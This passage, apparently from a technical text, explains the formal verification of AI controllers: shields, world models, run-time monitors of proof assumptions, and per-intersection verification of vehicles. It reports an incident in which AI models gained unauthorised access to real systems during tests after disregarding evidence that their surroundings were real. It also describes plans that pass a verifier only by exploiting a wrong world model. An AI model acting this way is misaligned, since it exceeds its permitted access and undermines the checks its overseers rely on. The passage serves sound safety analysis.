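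A world model can be incomplete and still support a valid proof, as long as it is cautious. The tank model leaves out the weather, the pipes and the owner, but its proof still holds if the limits on the flows are right. This defence of world models works well for equipment with known limits. It is much weaker for people, because a cautious model of them, like the one of rush-hour traffic, would make the verifier reject most useful actions.

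Another objection is that nobody can write down what "harm" means. Leahy and colleagues say that even the "reasonable" conduct people expect from each other is very hard to turn into requirements. Defenders can point out that many valuable specifications are narrow, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, but a proof of one covers only that requirement. The more jobs an AI has, the more kinds of harm its designers have to anticipate.

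Doubts about verifying very large AI systems are easier to answer. The verifier can check each proposed action or plan instead of the whole AI system, as the shield for the frozen lake does. An AI can also search for the proof, because a small, trusted program can check the result even if it took enormous effort to find.

If a more capable AI searches widely for a plan that completes its task and passes the verifier, it may find one that passes only because the world model is wrong. For example, suppose that turning on the hall light in a house also unlocks a door that must stay locked. If the world model omits that rule, the verifier would let the AI turn on the light. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Wider safety margins and software that compares the model's predictions with what happens both help, but neither removes the problem.

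### When the description of the AI goes out of date

Retraining the AI does not affect a shield's proof, because the proof never depended on the AI. This is the biggest practical advantage of shields over the methods in earlier sections, where a proof about an extracted tree, a network's reachable set or a query-built chain applies only to the version the engineer analysed. Leahy and colleagues want learning systems to assess how far a change has weakened their original verification, and perhaps to repeat it. They add that somebody would then have to verify the component that does this.

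For a query-built chain, a simpler remedy is to store the action the AI chose in each state and compare it with the action the AI takes in use. On the frozen lake, this list has at most eleven entries. As long as the actions match, the system follows the chain that the engineer checked. At the first mismatch, a backup controller can take over. The model can show that the task gets done, which the run-time check cannot, and the check detects when the model no longer applies.

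A model of the AI can also be wrong from the start if the AI behaves differently during tests. Testers may also be mistaken about the test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real, and it calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

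A run-time check works on the AI's actual commands, so it applies whether or not the AI treats the situation as a test. It still needs a correct list of what those commands can reach. A shield whose physical model left out the internet connection would have contained the same mistake as the test.

### Monitoring a proof's assumptions

A monitor can check during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. For the water tank, one line of code can check whether the level has risen by more than 2 litres in a second, which would mean the model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield guarantees nothing after such an event, because in their game the controller wins as soon as any behaviour falls outside the model.

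Assumptions about probabilities take longer to check. Suppose a proof assumes that a camera makes errors on one image in ten, and a monitor raises an alarm if it finds at least 17 errors in 100 images. If the assumption is true, the monitor raises a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the error rate has doubled, it raises an alarm about 81% of the time, but by then the AI has acted on 100 images. The monitor also needs another source of truth, such as a second sensor, to detect errors.

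The 2025 survey of assumptions by Li and colleagues puts the role of such monitors into a formula, which in words is:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) → (the real system has the property)

The survey collects 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and sorts the assumptions by subject. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27%. Of the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and its accuracy, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception combined. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the system contained one. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states, as do several of the closed-loop proofs for neural networks.

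One paper covered by the survey proved its system safe provided that at most a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. A monitor could check this assumption easily by counting the missing measurements. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state such limits for sensor noise, delays and missed detections, and show how the guarantee changes when the limits do. They also recommend stating the uncertainty about the collected data separately from the risk in a single run.

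The survey's percentages describe research papers, not products. The assumptions were sorted by hand, and the survey acknowledges that its search probably favoured papers about modelling and verification over papers about perception. Some papers may also have left out assumptions because of page limits.

Someone also has to design and verify how a system responds when a monitor detects a problem. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether. Leahy and colleagues also see a need for methods to distinguish a system that has left the conditions it was designed for from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. The distinction matters because a car can go back after leaving its permitted area, but if its model is wrong, it may not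 be safe anywhere.

### Verifying one location at a time

Schmidtke proposes verifying a vehicle at one mapped intersection at a time, which would make such assumptions small and easy to check. Engineers could build the physical models from the detailed road surveys that cities already have. A vehicle can determine its location from satellite signals and the time from a clock, so it can tell when it is about to leave the verified conditions. Schmidtke suggests that the first autonomous vehicles might be "Sunday drivers" that operate only at certain times and places. Within those limits, the manufacturer would take full legal responsibility.

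Before the vehicle leaves a verified area, it has to hand over to the driver or stop. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 139 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to respond. If the driver doesn't respond, it needs about 19 more metres to stop with moderate braking, so it has to start the handover about 158 metres before the edge of the verified area. If the verified intersections were isolated, the driver would have to take over all the time, so the method becomes practical only when verified areas join up into whole routes.

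Verifying a city one intersection at a time requires many proofs, and every change to the driving software makes them out of date. A city with 5,000 intersections would need 5,000 hours of computing after each update if each intersection took one hour. The proofs are independent, so 200 computers could finish them in 25 hours. The one-hour estimate is doubtful, however, because it assumes that a tool can verify how the driving software reacts to camera images at an intersection.

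Satellite location data also doesn't show whether an intersection has roadworks, a fallen tree or a broken traffic light. The car would need monitors for such conditions, which are difficult to sense. Schmidtke's idea is still a sound way to divide the work, because it gives manufacturers a reason to state exactly where and when their proof applies.

The method may suit a building better than a car, because a building stays in one place. The verified conditions could be outdoor temperatures from −10 to 35 degrees, at most 50 people inside, and an approved list of user rules. If a monitor found 60 people in the building or an unapproved rule, a simple thermostat could take over the heating. No one would have to step in, as a driver might in a car, and the engineer could verify the thermostat with the methods that worked for the room with one heater.
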